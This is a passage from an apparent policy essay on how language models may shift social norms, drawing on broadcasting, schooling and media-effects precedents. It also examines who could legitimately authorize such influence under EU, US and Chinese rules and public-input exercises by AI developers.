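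However, a census records births but doesn't measure what people expect of one another. Some women may have wanted a life like a heroine's while their neighbors still expected large families. The study therefore shows only that behavior changed, though norms probably changed too.

### A radio drama and a shared stereo

An experiment in Rwanda came closer to measuring norms. Ten years after the 1994 genocide, a nongovernmental organization produced *New Dawn*, a radio soap opera about two communities whose conflict resembles that between Hutus and Tutsis. Paluck, in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), matched 12 real communities in pairs and randomly assigned one in each pair to hear *New Dawn* and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Each month for a year, forty adults in each community gathered to listen to four episodes.

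The program's explicit lessons about violence and trauma mostly failed. On seven statements of belief, such as whether bystanders share responsibility for violence, listeners did not reliably move in the intended direction, and they became less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma. But they did move on four of the five relevant statements that Paluck classed as social norms. Someone with a 50 percent chance of telling their children to marry within their own group would have had roughly a 40 percent chance after a year of listening to *New Dawn*. Listeners also became more likely to think that people should speak up when they disagree.

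At the end, the researchers gave each community a portable stereo and noted how people decided who would look after it. In the control communities, somebody usually proposed giving it to the local official and the rest agreed. Listeners to *New Dawn* argued more, raising seven dissenting proposals across their six communities, compared with one in the control communities.

Some of the norm statements could also be read as personal opinions, though. "It is naive to trust" is about what the speaker thinks is wise, and the statement about marriage is about what the speaker would advise. Responses to the item that most clearly describes other people, "There is mistrust in my community", did not change. In Bicchieri's terms, the experiment is good evidence that people changed how they acted and how they thought one should act, but weaker evidence that they changed what they expected of each other.

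Paluck thinks it mattered that people listened together, because each listener could see that the neighbors had heard the same message and how they reacted. A chatbot user reads the answer alone and doesn't see how others react to theirs. If Paluck is right, a model is less able than a village radio to change shared expectations directly, and can do so only through what its users then write and say to others. The experiment did not test whether listening together mattered, because people in both groups listened with others.

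### A new politics textbook

China introduced a new high-school politics curriculum to nearly every province in stages, from the first four in 2004 to the last five in 2010. The government was open about its purpose. One textbook author described writing the new books as "an act at the state level". For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. In many provinces, students who had started a year apart had used entirely different textbooks. Comparing such students across provinces allowed the researchers to separate the curriculum's effect from lasting regional differences and nationwide changes.

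The new curriculum shifted students' views on governance, political institutions and the economy by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in the direction the government wanted. Students who had used it trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more skeptical of free markets. On the typical question, the curriculum persuaded about 8 percent of those who would otherwise not have held the intended view. An earlier study estimated the equivalent figure for Fox News at 3 to 8 percent.

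The new books didn't change all the views the government wanted to change. Students' sense of national identity barely changed, and their views on the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction from what the government wanted, though neither result was statistically significant. Some students may have given safe answers to questions about officials, but that would explain the difference in answers only if the new books had made students more cautious. Students' trust in banks, charities and people in general did not change.

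The shift among the Chinese students is about as large as the 0.14 SD difference between readers of GPT-4o's default history summaries and readers of Wikipedia. But researchers measured that difference within minutes of reading, while the students had often finished the course years earlier. The students had also studied it for three years, usually while preparing for a university entrance exam. Similar effect sizes can therefore come from very different kinds of influence, and nobody has shown that the effect of a chatbot's default lean is as lasting as that of a school course.

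### Fair broadcasters and free newspapers

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, adopted the fairness doctrine in 1949. The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* (2011) describes the two duties it gave stations. A station had to devote a reasonable amount of time to controversial issues of public importance, and it had to give people with opposing views a chance to be heard. It had to find suitable speakers itself and, if no sponsor would pay, give them free time. The FCC considered only whether a station had acted reasonably and in good faith, but a station that violated the doctrine badly enough could lose its license.

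A related rule covered personal attacks. In the 1960s a small Pennsylvania station broadcast a program in which the preacher Billy James Hargis accused the journalist Fred Cook of having worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for time to reply, and the station refused. The Supreme Court sided with Cook in 1969.

In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*, the U.S. Supreme Court based its argument on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. If a hundred people want to broadcast and there are only ten frequencies, the government has to turn ninety of them away, or nobody will hear anything. The ten who get licenses have no better right to speak than the others, so the government may require them to act as a "proxy or fiduciary" for their community and to present views that would otherwise go unheard. The Court held that the rights of viewers and listeners come before those of broadcasters.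 The stations warned that they would avoid controversy if they had to provide airtime after every on-air attack, but the Court called this speculative and left room to reconsider.

Five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled differently for newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it unanimously struck down a 1913 Florida law that required any newspaper that attacked a candidate's character or record to print the candidate's reply free of charge. The law's defenders argued that newspapers had also become a concentrated power, because most cities had only one, chains owned many of them, and syndicated columnists gave readers across the country much the same opinions. The Court set out this argument at length and said it might have some validity, but held that ordering an editor to print something is as much a command as ordering the editor not to. According to the summary of the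 ruling on the University of Oregon's *J385* course page, the law would have been unconstitutional even if printing replies had cost newspapers nothing, because it interfered with editors' choices.

By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the stations' warning was right. It mostly penalized stations for leaving out opposing views and rarely for ignoring an issue, so saying nothing was the safest course. One station in Southern California dropped a series on religious cults that it had already spent money preparing. Much of this evidence came from broadcasters, who wanted the rule abolished. But Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa later found that the share of AM radio stations with news, talk and similar formats rose from about 7 percent in 1987 to about 28 percent in 1995. That fits the FCC's view, although music was also moving to FM at the time, which may explain some of the rise.

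Congress tried to save the doctrine by writing it into law. The bill passed the House 302 to 102 and the Senate 59 to 31 (Los Angeles Times, 1987), but President Reagan vetoed it. The FCC then voted 4 to 0 to abolish the doctrine (Reagan Library). An appeals court upheld the decision without ruling on whether the doctrine violated free speech, and the Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*.

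### Impartiality in Britain and variety in Germany

The Communications Act 2003 still requires British broadcasters to present news with "due impartiality", and the regulator Ofcom enforces the requirement. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of program, so a station needn't give every view equal time.

The duty depends on sorting programs into types, which can be difficult. Ofcom also has a rule that normally keeps politicians from presenting news programs. It found that the channel GB News had broken this rule with a show hosted by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a member of Parliament. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) explains that a High Court judge disagreed because the show was a current affairs program, even though it included news. According to Press Gazette, the judge threw out two of Ofcom's decisions, and Ofcom withdrew three more and dropped five investigations.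 Nobody had claimed that the content itself was one-sided. Ofcom's *Politicians presenting news* (2025) proposed extending the rule to news in any kind of program, but that October the regulator kept the old wording and issued new guidance instead. A chatbot conversation would be even harder to classify, since it can cover a recipe, a strike and a wedding invitation.

In 1961, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from setting up a television company under federal control. It held that broadcasting has too much influence on opinion to be in the hands of the state or any one social group, and that drama and music, like news, can influence opinion. In 1981 it added that legislators would have to ensure a variety of views even if frequencies became plentiful, because they could not rely on a market to provide it. German public broadcasters have supervisory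 councils with members from churches, unions and many other groups.

German courts judge public broadcasting by its output as a whole rather than by single programs. In October 2025 the country's highest administrative court held that the compulsory broadcasting fee would become unconstitutional only if the public stations' combined programs fell grossly short on variety over a long period.

### What schools may teach

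Pupils can't switch off a lesson, so courts have limited what schools may do with them. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the US Supreme Court ruled that a school could not expel Jehovah's Witnesses for refusing to salute the flag. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that no official "can prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or other matters of opinion. The ruling protects pupils from having to profess a belief, but schools may still teach history and government in the hope of making them patriotic.

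European human rights law also limits the lessons themselves. In *Kjeldsen* (1976), three Danish couples objected to compulsory sex education in state schools. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them because the lessons conveyed information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and did not try to indoctrinate. The court accepted that almost any subject touches on some parents' convictions, so a right to exempt children from every such lesson would make public education impossible.

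In *Folgerø* (2007), the same court ruled against Norway by nine votes to eight. A compulsory course on religion and philosophy gave Christianity more space than other beliefs and treated it differently in kind. Parents could ask for their children to sit out some activities, but they had to find out in advance what each lesson would contain and explain their objections, which could mean revealing their own beliefs. The majority considered this too great a burden for the exemption to make up for the imbalance.

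The US Supreme Court went further in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). A Maryland school district had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its English lessons for young children. It let parents withdraw their children from these lessons at first, but later ended that option. Muslim and Christian parents sued, and the Court ruled six to three that, while the case continued, the district had to tell them when the books would be used and let their children leave the room. One book, *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, is about a girl who worries that her uncle will have less time for her after he marries a man. The other characters treat the wedding as good news, though the book doesn't argue for same-sex marriage. The majority thought that presenting the wedding this way to young children conveyed a moral message, which could burden parents' religious freedom.

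The dissenting justices replied that merely exposing children to an idea doesn't coerce anyone. They also feared that schools would drop books to avoid handling objections, much as radio stations had dropped controversial subjects. The ruling protects religious parents but gives no similar right to parents with secular objections.

### Who should decide what children learn

Courts limit what schools can do, but someone still has to choose the lessons. In *Democratic Education* (1987), the political theorist Amy Gutmann argues that parents, citizens and professional educators should share this authority. A society has to pass on some values to its children, and she thinks a democracy should do so deliberately, through decisions that citizens can debate and change, a process she calls "conscious social reproduction".

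Gutmann sets two limits on the majority. It may not use schools to stop children from considering rival ideas of a good life and a good society, and it may not exclude any child who can be educated. Children need both protections to take part in these decisions as adults. A school board that banned every book critical of the government would violate the first limit even if most voters approved.

William Galston objects that this gives too much weight to critical reflection. He thinks a free society has room for people who live by a tradition they have never questioned, and that the state shouldn't train their children to question it. Stephen Gilles would give parents most of the authority, since they usually care more about their own children than officials do. Gutmann can answer that children don't belong to their parents any more than to the state.

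Harry Brighouse argues that a government is legitimate only if its citizens could freely consent to it, but schools that teach loyalty to the government help to produce that consent. The Chinese students who trusted officials more after reading the new textbook are an example. Brighouse would allow civic education only if schools also taught children to examine the values they were learning. A norm that a chatbot helped to spread raises the same problem, since users may approve of it partly because of the chatbot.

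### What carries over to language models

| | Broadcasting | Public schools | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few frequencies | Most families have few alternatives | No fixed limit, but few popular assistants |
| Captive audience | Viewers can switch off | Pupils must attend | Users can leave, but other people still meet the new norm |
| Visibility | Everyone gets the same program | Anyone can read the textbook | Private answers, different each time |
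| Opt-out | Change the channel | Sometimes, at a parent's request | Change settings or stop using it |
| Who answers to whom | Stations to a regulator | Schools to boards, ministries and courts | Developers mainly to owners and customers |

The spectrum-scarcity argument in *Red Lion* doesn't apply to language models. One company's model doesn't interfere with another's, and developers don't receive frequencies that the government has denied to others. Popular assistants are few because building one and reaching a large audience costs a great deal, which is roughly why newspapers were few in 1974. In *Tornillo*, the Supreme Court held that this kind of concentration doesn't justify making a publisher carry other people's views. There are also wider objections about free expression.

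Germany's reason for securing variety fits chatbots better because it doesn't depend on scarcity. It rests on two claims, that a medium has great influence on opinion and that competition can't be relied on to provide different views. Studies that found similar leans in rival companies' models support the claim about competition. The claim about influence is less certain, because eight weeks of covert argument changed people's views on universal basic income only a little. The case for German-style duties on developers would need better evidence of lasting influence.

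The captive audience argument mostly fails for adults. Shapiro notes in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* that as the scarcity argument became less convincing, the Supreme Court turned to the idea that broadcasting intrudes into the home. A chatbot intrudes less than a radio because it normally answers only when someone writes to it. The argument is stronger if a school requires pupils to use an assistant. The school would then be choosing what a captive audience reads, and a European court could reasonably apply the standard of objective and pluralistic teaching to the assistant's answers as well as to the textbook.

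The cousin who receives a candid refusal is not captive in this legal sense, because no one made her listen to a chatbot. Her position is like that of a Brazilian woman who has no television but whose neighbors begin to find large families odd. *Red Lion* protects listeners and *Mahmoud* protects parents, but neither gives a legal claim to someone a message affects only by changing other people's expectations.

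The biggest practical difference between these precedents and chatbots is visibility. Cook could demand a reply because he could find out what the station had said about him and who had heard it. Cantoni's team could count words in the old and new Chinese textbooks, and found that "election" appeared 2 times in the old ones and 120 times in the new. A right of reply to a chatbot would make little sense, because its answers to other people are private and no later broadcast reaches the same audience. The German practice of judging the whole output over a long period is more useful. For a model, this would mean testing thousands of answers for a common lean and publishing the results with the guidelines behind them.

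Fairness rules would also have to cover more than openly controversial subjects. The fairness doctrine applied to issues that people recognized as controversial, and Ofcom's strictest duties concern news and political controversy. Neither would naturally have covered how many children Globo gave its heroines. Similarly, a developer could make its model scrupulously balanced on abortion and elections while every letter the model drafted favored candor over tact. The German court recognized this gap in its 1961 remark about drama and music, but nobody has a workable test of balance for manners.

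Opt-outs carry over to language models only in part. *Folgerø* suggests, sensibly, that people must be able to find out without unreasonable effort what they are opting out of. A style setting fails that condition if the developer hasn't disclosed which way the model leans by default. Even a perfect opt-out protects only the person who uses it, so a child who leaves the room while the teacher reads *Uncle Bobby's Wedding* still goes back to classmates who have heard it.

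Gutmann's argument doesn't give developers any authority, since they are not parents, elected officials or teachers appointed by a public body. In her theory, teachers' expertise counts alongside citizens' power to overrule them. Users can't overrule a guideline, so a company's staff are not comparable to professional educators, even if they know the model best. Developers can still respect her first limit by not narrowing the range of views their users are able to consider, whether or not anyone has given them permission to influence those users.

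### Capture and failure

Public oversight of broadcasting has often served the officials in charge of it. According to the 2008 version of La Ferrara and colleagues' paper, Brazil's military government chose the television network Globo as its partner and subsidized loans for television sets to help unify the country. After the return to elected government, President José Sarney's administration gave many broadcasting licenses to companies associated with congressmen who later voted to extend his term from four years to five.

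Even so, the generals didn't control how Globo affected family life. They were more interested in settling remote regions than in family planning, and some novelas came from writers in trouble with the regime, who used them to promote women's independence and criticize machismo. Choosing who could broadcast evidently didn't let the government choose which norms would change, and a government that picked a favored AI company might be just as surprised by the results.

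The fairness doctrine had a partisan history too. The journalist Fred Friendly reported in the 1970s that people working for the Democratic Party had organized complaints under the doctrine to wear down right-wing radio stations, and that Cook had ties to this effort. The Supreme Court defended the doctrine as a protection for listeners, but people had also used it to make some opinions expensive to broadcast. Any duty of balance for language models would invite similar campaigns, because whoever files the most complaints influences which of a model's leanings get attention.

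Broadcasting had a worse outcome in Rwanda. Paluck describes how the station RTLM began as talk radio in 1993 and gradually added jokes and commentary against Tutsis, until observers considered it an arm of the extremist Hutu government. An international tribunal later convicted its founders of crimes of genocide. A rule requiring balance would not have helped while the people in power wanted the broadcasts. The Chinese textbook reform raises a milder form of the same problem. It largely worked as intended, and the students it was meant to influence had no independent body to appeal to.

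Germany has tried to design its institutions to resist capture. In 2009 conservative politicians on the administrative board of the public broadcaster ZDF blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, over the objections of its director. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that politicians and others close to the state could hold no more than a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. They had held about 44 percent of the seats on its television council. The dispute became public, and the court could count the seats. But if a minister phoned an AI company and the company changed a guideline the following week, outsiders might never know there was anything to challenge.

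## Who could authorize a model's influence on public norms

A minister who secretly gets an AI company to change a guideline influences public norms without anyone's permission, and so does a company that writes the guideline itself. It is less clear who could authorize such influence, that is, who has the standing to permit it on behalf of the people affected.

### What valid authorization would need

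When a small child needs an operation, a parent has the standing to agree to it. The surgeon tells her what the operation is likely to do, and she can change her mind until it starts. The law also protects the child from some choices, so she can't agree to sell a kidney. Permission to influence a society's norms would have to meet similar conditions:

- *Standing.* Whoever gives permission must be entitled to speak for everyone the norm will govern, including people who have never used a chatbot. Users' own consent falls short here.
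- *Knowledge.* They must know which way the model leans and roughly how much it changes what people expect of each other.
- *Power to limit or revoke.* They must be able to set conditions and withdraw permission. Otherwise the company is only informing them.
- *Protection for minorities.* Some changes must be off limits even if most people want them, such as a default that treats a minority's customs as bad manners.

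People consenting to a model's influence on norms would have more trouble knowing what they are agreeing to, and withdrawing consent later, than people consenting to surgery. Nobody can measure a model's effect on norms until many people have used it, so the first permission would have to be provisional, perhaps for a year, with surveys of people's expectations before and after. Withdrawing permission may also come too late. If hosts no longer recognize a polite excuse, changing the guideline won't bring it back. The people who decide on renewal will have lived with the model's influence by then, but they could at least compare the surveys to see what had changed.

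### Developers and the people they consult

Developers are well placed to know which norms a model favors and to correct it. But nobody chose them to speak for the people whose manners their models affect, and they profit from the models they would be approving. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how their models should behave, which could give them some of the legitimacy they lack.

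In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The voting revealed two groups with different opinions, and the researchers favored statements that both groups supported. They scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 80 percent of voters belong to the larger group. A statement supported by 90 percent of that group and 20 percent of the other has 76 percent support overall, but it scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement supported by 70 percent of each group has only 70 percent support overall, but it ranks higher because it scores 0.49. This method protects a minority only if the minority is large enough to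 show up as a group.

The public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each set of rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a test covering nine characteristics, such as age and disability. The two models were about equally capable and had similar political leanings. Anthropic later took a principle on disability from the experiment and added it to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

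In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to difficult requests and explain their choices. Their views mostly matched OpenAI's Model Spec. The company revised the Spec where it accepted their objections but rejected a proposal to allow political messages tailored to particular groups, because of the risk of mass persuasion.

Both exercises influenced the companies' rules, but neither amounted to authorization. The companies chose the questions and decided which answers to accept. Participants judged how a chatbot should respond without evidence of how its responses would affect norms, and they had no power to demand changes later.

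A citizens' panel would have more authority if a public body convened it and had to respond to its findings. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens heard evidence on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended legalizing it. A parliamentary committee then examined the question, and 66 percent of voters approved the necessary constitutional change in 2018. Parliament and the voters kept the power to decide throughout. A panel on language models could similarly study the measured effects of a default and advise a legislature on whether to allow that default.

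Random selection can miss small groups, though. If one person in 200 belongs to a religious minority, a panel of 100 has a 61 percent chance of including none of them, and a panel of 1,000 would include about five. Such minorities would need reserved places or a court that could overrule the panel.

### European law and accidental leans

Freely elected legislatures have the best claim to authorize a model's influence on public norms. Of the four main sets of rules that bear on that influence, only the two European ones come from an elected legislature.

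| Rules | Who must follow them | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Fully enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), duty on civic discourse | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | In force, but binding on ChatGPT only from January 2027 |
| US order on ideological neutrality | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | In force through contract terms |
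| China's interim measures on generative AI | Services open to the public in China | In force since August 2023 |

These rules restrict some kinds of influence and leave the rest legal, but none of them authorizes a company to change a norm.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must result from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to, for example, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

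Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a model's accidental bias when it edits posts is unlikely to qualify as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act. Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, supports a broader reading because it includes foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes among systemic risks and describes these risks as increasing with a model's reach. But a company could reply that such bias isn't specific to the most advanced models, since Tsirtsis and colleagues also found it in small models that anyone can download.

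A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested that a draft of the code made it "entirely voluntary" to assess risks to democracy. The final text, published in *AI Act Documents*, tells companies to consider democratic processes and concentration of power when they list possible risks, but the companies judge which of these are systemic.

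Signatories must always treat four risks as systemic. One is harmful manipulation, meaning the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. A model's accidental preference for candor over tact is neither strategic nor targeted, so a signatory could assess manipulation risk thoroughly without testing for it.

The DSA fits accidental leans better. Its Article 34, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large platforms and search engines to assess any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse. The duty covers effects of a service's design as well as its misuse, whether or not they are intended. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count biased editing as a systemic risk, because nobody has yet shown that it harms civic discourse. The word "foreseeable" weakens this argument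 because it covers harm that hasn't happened yet.

Companies have interpreted the duty narrowly. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) examined the risk reports for seven services and found that the reports mostly blamed bad actors and treated civic discourse as a matter of protecting elections from disinformation. LinkedIn, which still had its button for improving posts when the reports came out, largely concluded that its professional focus reduced the risk. The first report from the European board that oversees the DSA was also narrow, and *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticizes it for covering only risks that had already materialized.

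The stricter duties of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) will soon apply to a chatbot. In August 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT would count as a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. They add that it is unsettled how far the duties extend to conversations without a web search. A request for help declining a wedding invitation, for example, doesn't need one. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess.

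The designation will also help with the condition of knowledge, because approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. The EU's AI Office is interested in data on everyday use too, and in July 2026 it explained to the code's signatories how such data could help them assess risks, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

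### American and Chinese rules on content

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers only language models that federal agencies buy. It calls for these models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. The word "intentionally" excludes unintended leanings, as it does in OpenAI's promise about its system messages.

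The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies have to request basic documents about each model and give their staff a way to report biased outputs. Agencies may also request system instructions and bias test results. These could give officials a good idea of a model's biases, but companies don't have to show the public what they show the agencies. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

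The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, has also written contract terms for AI. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that the final terms adopted some changes that industry groups wanted and applied from October 19, 2026.

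China's measures go much further. Chatbots open to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce prohibited content, such as material that undermines state power or national unity. Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable.

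These tests can catch an accidental lean because they apply to a model's answers, whatever its developer intended. China's government therefore has some of the knowledge and much of the power that authorization requires. But it doesn't face competitive elections, and these rules don't protect a minority whose views count as a threat to national unity.

### Government power over what people think

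A government could suppress views it dislikes even under a neutrality rule. The American order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma, although many Americans consider these ideas a matter of basic fairness. A later president could keep the same rule and name a different dogma. Either way, officials would decide which moral views count as neutral, and companies that want federal contracts would have a reason to agree with them.

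American law limits how far this could go. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court held that correcting the balance of private speech is not the government's job. Courts have not settled how far that ruling protects a chatbot's answers. The order largely avoids the issue because the government is acting as a customer, and the White House accepts that it should be hesitant to regulate what private companies' models do.

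Defenders of public oversight can reply that an arm's-length body could hold the authority instead of ministers. It would have its own funding, fixed terms for its members and a duty to publish its reasons, and courts could review its decisions. Germany's limit on politicians' seats at its broadcaster ZDF serves a similar purpose. The EU doesn't yet have such a body for language models. The Commission supervises systemic risks from the largest services and models, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. Commissioners, most of them former politicians, also propose laws and negotiate trade deals.

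A regulator independent of ministers may still have opinions about manners, so limiting its powers would make it safer. It could require companies to run standard tests, publish the results and survey changes in norms, without deciding how candid people should be. The choice of test questions would still give the regulator some influence, because leanings in a model that nobody tests for would get less attention.

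An arm's-length body also has weaker standing than a legislature, because nobody elected its members. It could tell a society what a model is doing, but someone else would have to decide whether to allow it. Leaving this to a legislature brings back some of the original worry, although legislators would have to decide in public and could lose their seats over the decision.

### Many models instead of permission

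Perhaps this influence shouldn't require anyone's authorization. Novelists don't need society's permission to influence norms, partly because there are so many of them and they disagree. If people used many models that leaned in different directions, each developer's policy might have too little influence to need authorization. Nobody would have to define neutrality, and a minority could use a model that suited its own customs.

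How well this works depends on how different the models are. Suppose *N* equally popular models each lean one way or the other on some question, with both directions equally likely and the same typical size of lean for every model. If the leans are unrelated, their average is typically 1/√*N* times the size of a single model's lean. If half of the variance in leans comes from something the models share, such as training text, the average is typically √(0.5 + 0.5/*N*) times that size.

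| Number of models | Average lean if leans are unrelated | Average lean if half the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 100 | 10% | 71% |

When models share a large part of their lean, using five of them cancels little of it, and adding another 95 hardly helps. The evidence that rival developers' models lean alike is therefore a serious problem for dispersal. People can download and modify eight of the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested, so openness alone doesn't make models lean differently.

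Training a model on different text might change its lean. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. Governments could fund more such projects, but a new developer that uses the same text and methods as existing models will probably reproduce their lean.

Competition can also make models lean the same way. If people prefer flattering advice in everyday use, as they did in experiments, adding rivals would give every company more reason to flatter. Dispersing influence among companies works better against leans that users don't care about or can't agree on, such as how candid a refusal should be.

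Even if dispersal succeeded, people might pick models that share their views and then find it harder to understand each other's manners. Some would accept this in exchange for freedom, since it already happens with newspapers and churches. Dispersal also doesn't meet the conditions for authorization, because no one knows or controls the total effect. Its defenders have to argue that the influence no longer needs permission, an argument that is more convincing if people can see how the models differ and switch between them.

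### One model in many countries

Even a perfectly democratic legislature represents only its own country. If the US Congress approved a default for ChatGPT, that vote would give the company no standing to change manners in Brazil. Foreign models can also influence Americans. American participants in the eight-week persuasion experiment could choose a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. China's measures apply only to services within China, but if a developer trains a single model to satisfy them, they may have some effect on users elsewhere.

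Governments can also treat each other's rules as a source of bias. The Office of Management and Budget suggests that American agencies may ask whether a company has modified its model to comply with a foreign regulation. If the EU required a company to correct a bias in its model that Europeans considered harmful, an American official might see the correction as an ideological judgment. The company might then have to choose which government to satisfy or maintain two versions of the model.

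Separate versions would solve part of the problem. A company can easily give its model different system instructions in each country, so each society could choose its own defaults. This works less well for tendencies that come from training, which are much more expensive to change. National borders also don't match the groups that share norms. A default for Spanish that suited Spain might sound rude in Mexico, and a language such as Kurdish has speakers in several countries but no state of its own. The DSA partly accounts for this by requiring companies to consider regional and linguistic differences when they assess risks.

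Small countries have little power to demand their own version of a model. The EU can threaten to fine a company that wants to keep hundreds of millions of customers there, but Iceland has only about 400,000 people. Its government worked with OpenAI in 2023, and about 40 volunteers helped teach GPT-4 better Icelandic. The project gave Icelanders some influence over how the model used their language, but only because OpenAI was willing to cooperate.

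A default set for one country would also affect people in other countries, because people write to friends and relatives abroad. If Ireland chose tact as the default for language models and the United States chose candor, a bride in Dublin would still get blunt replies from cousins in Boston declining her wedding invitation.
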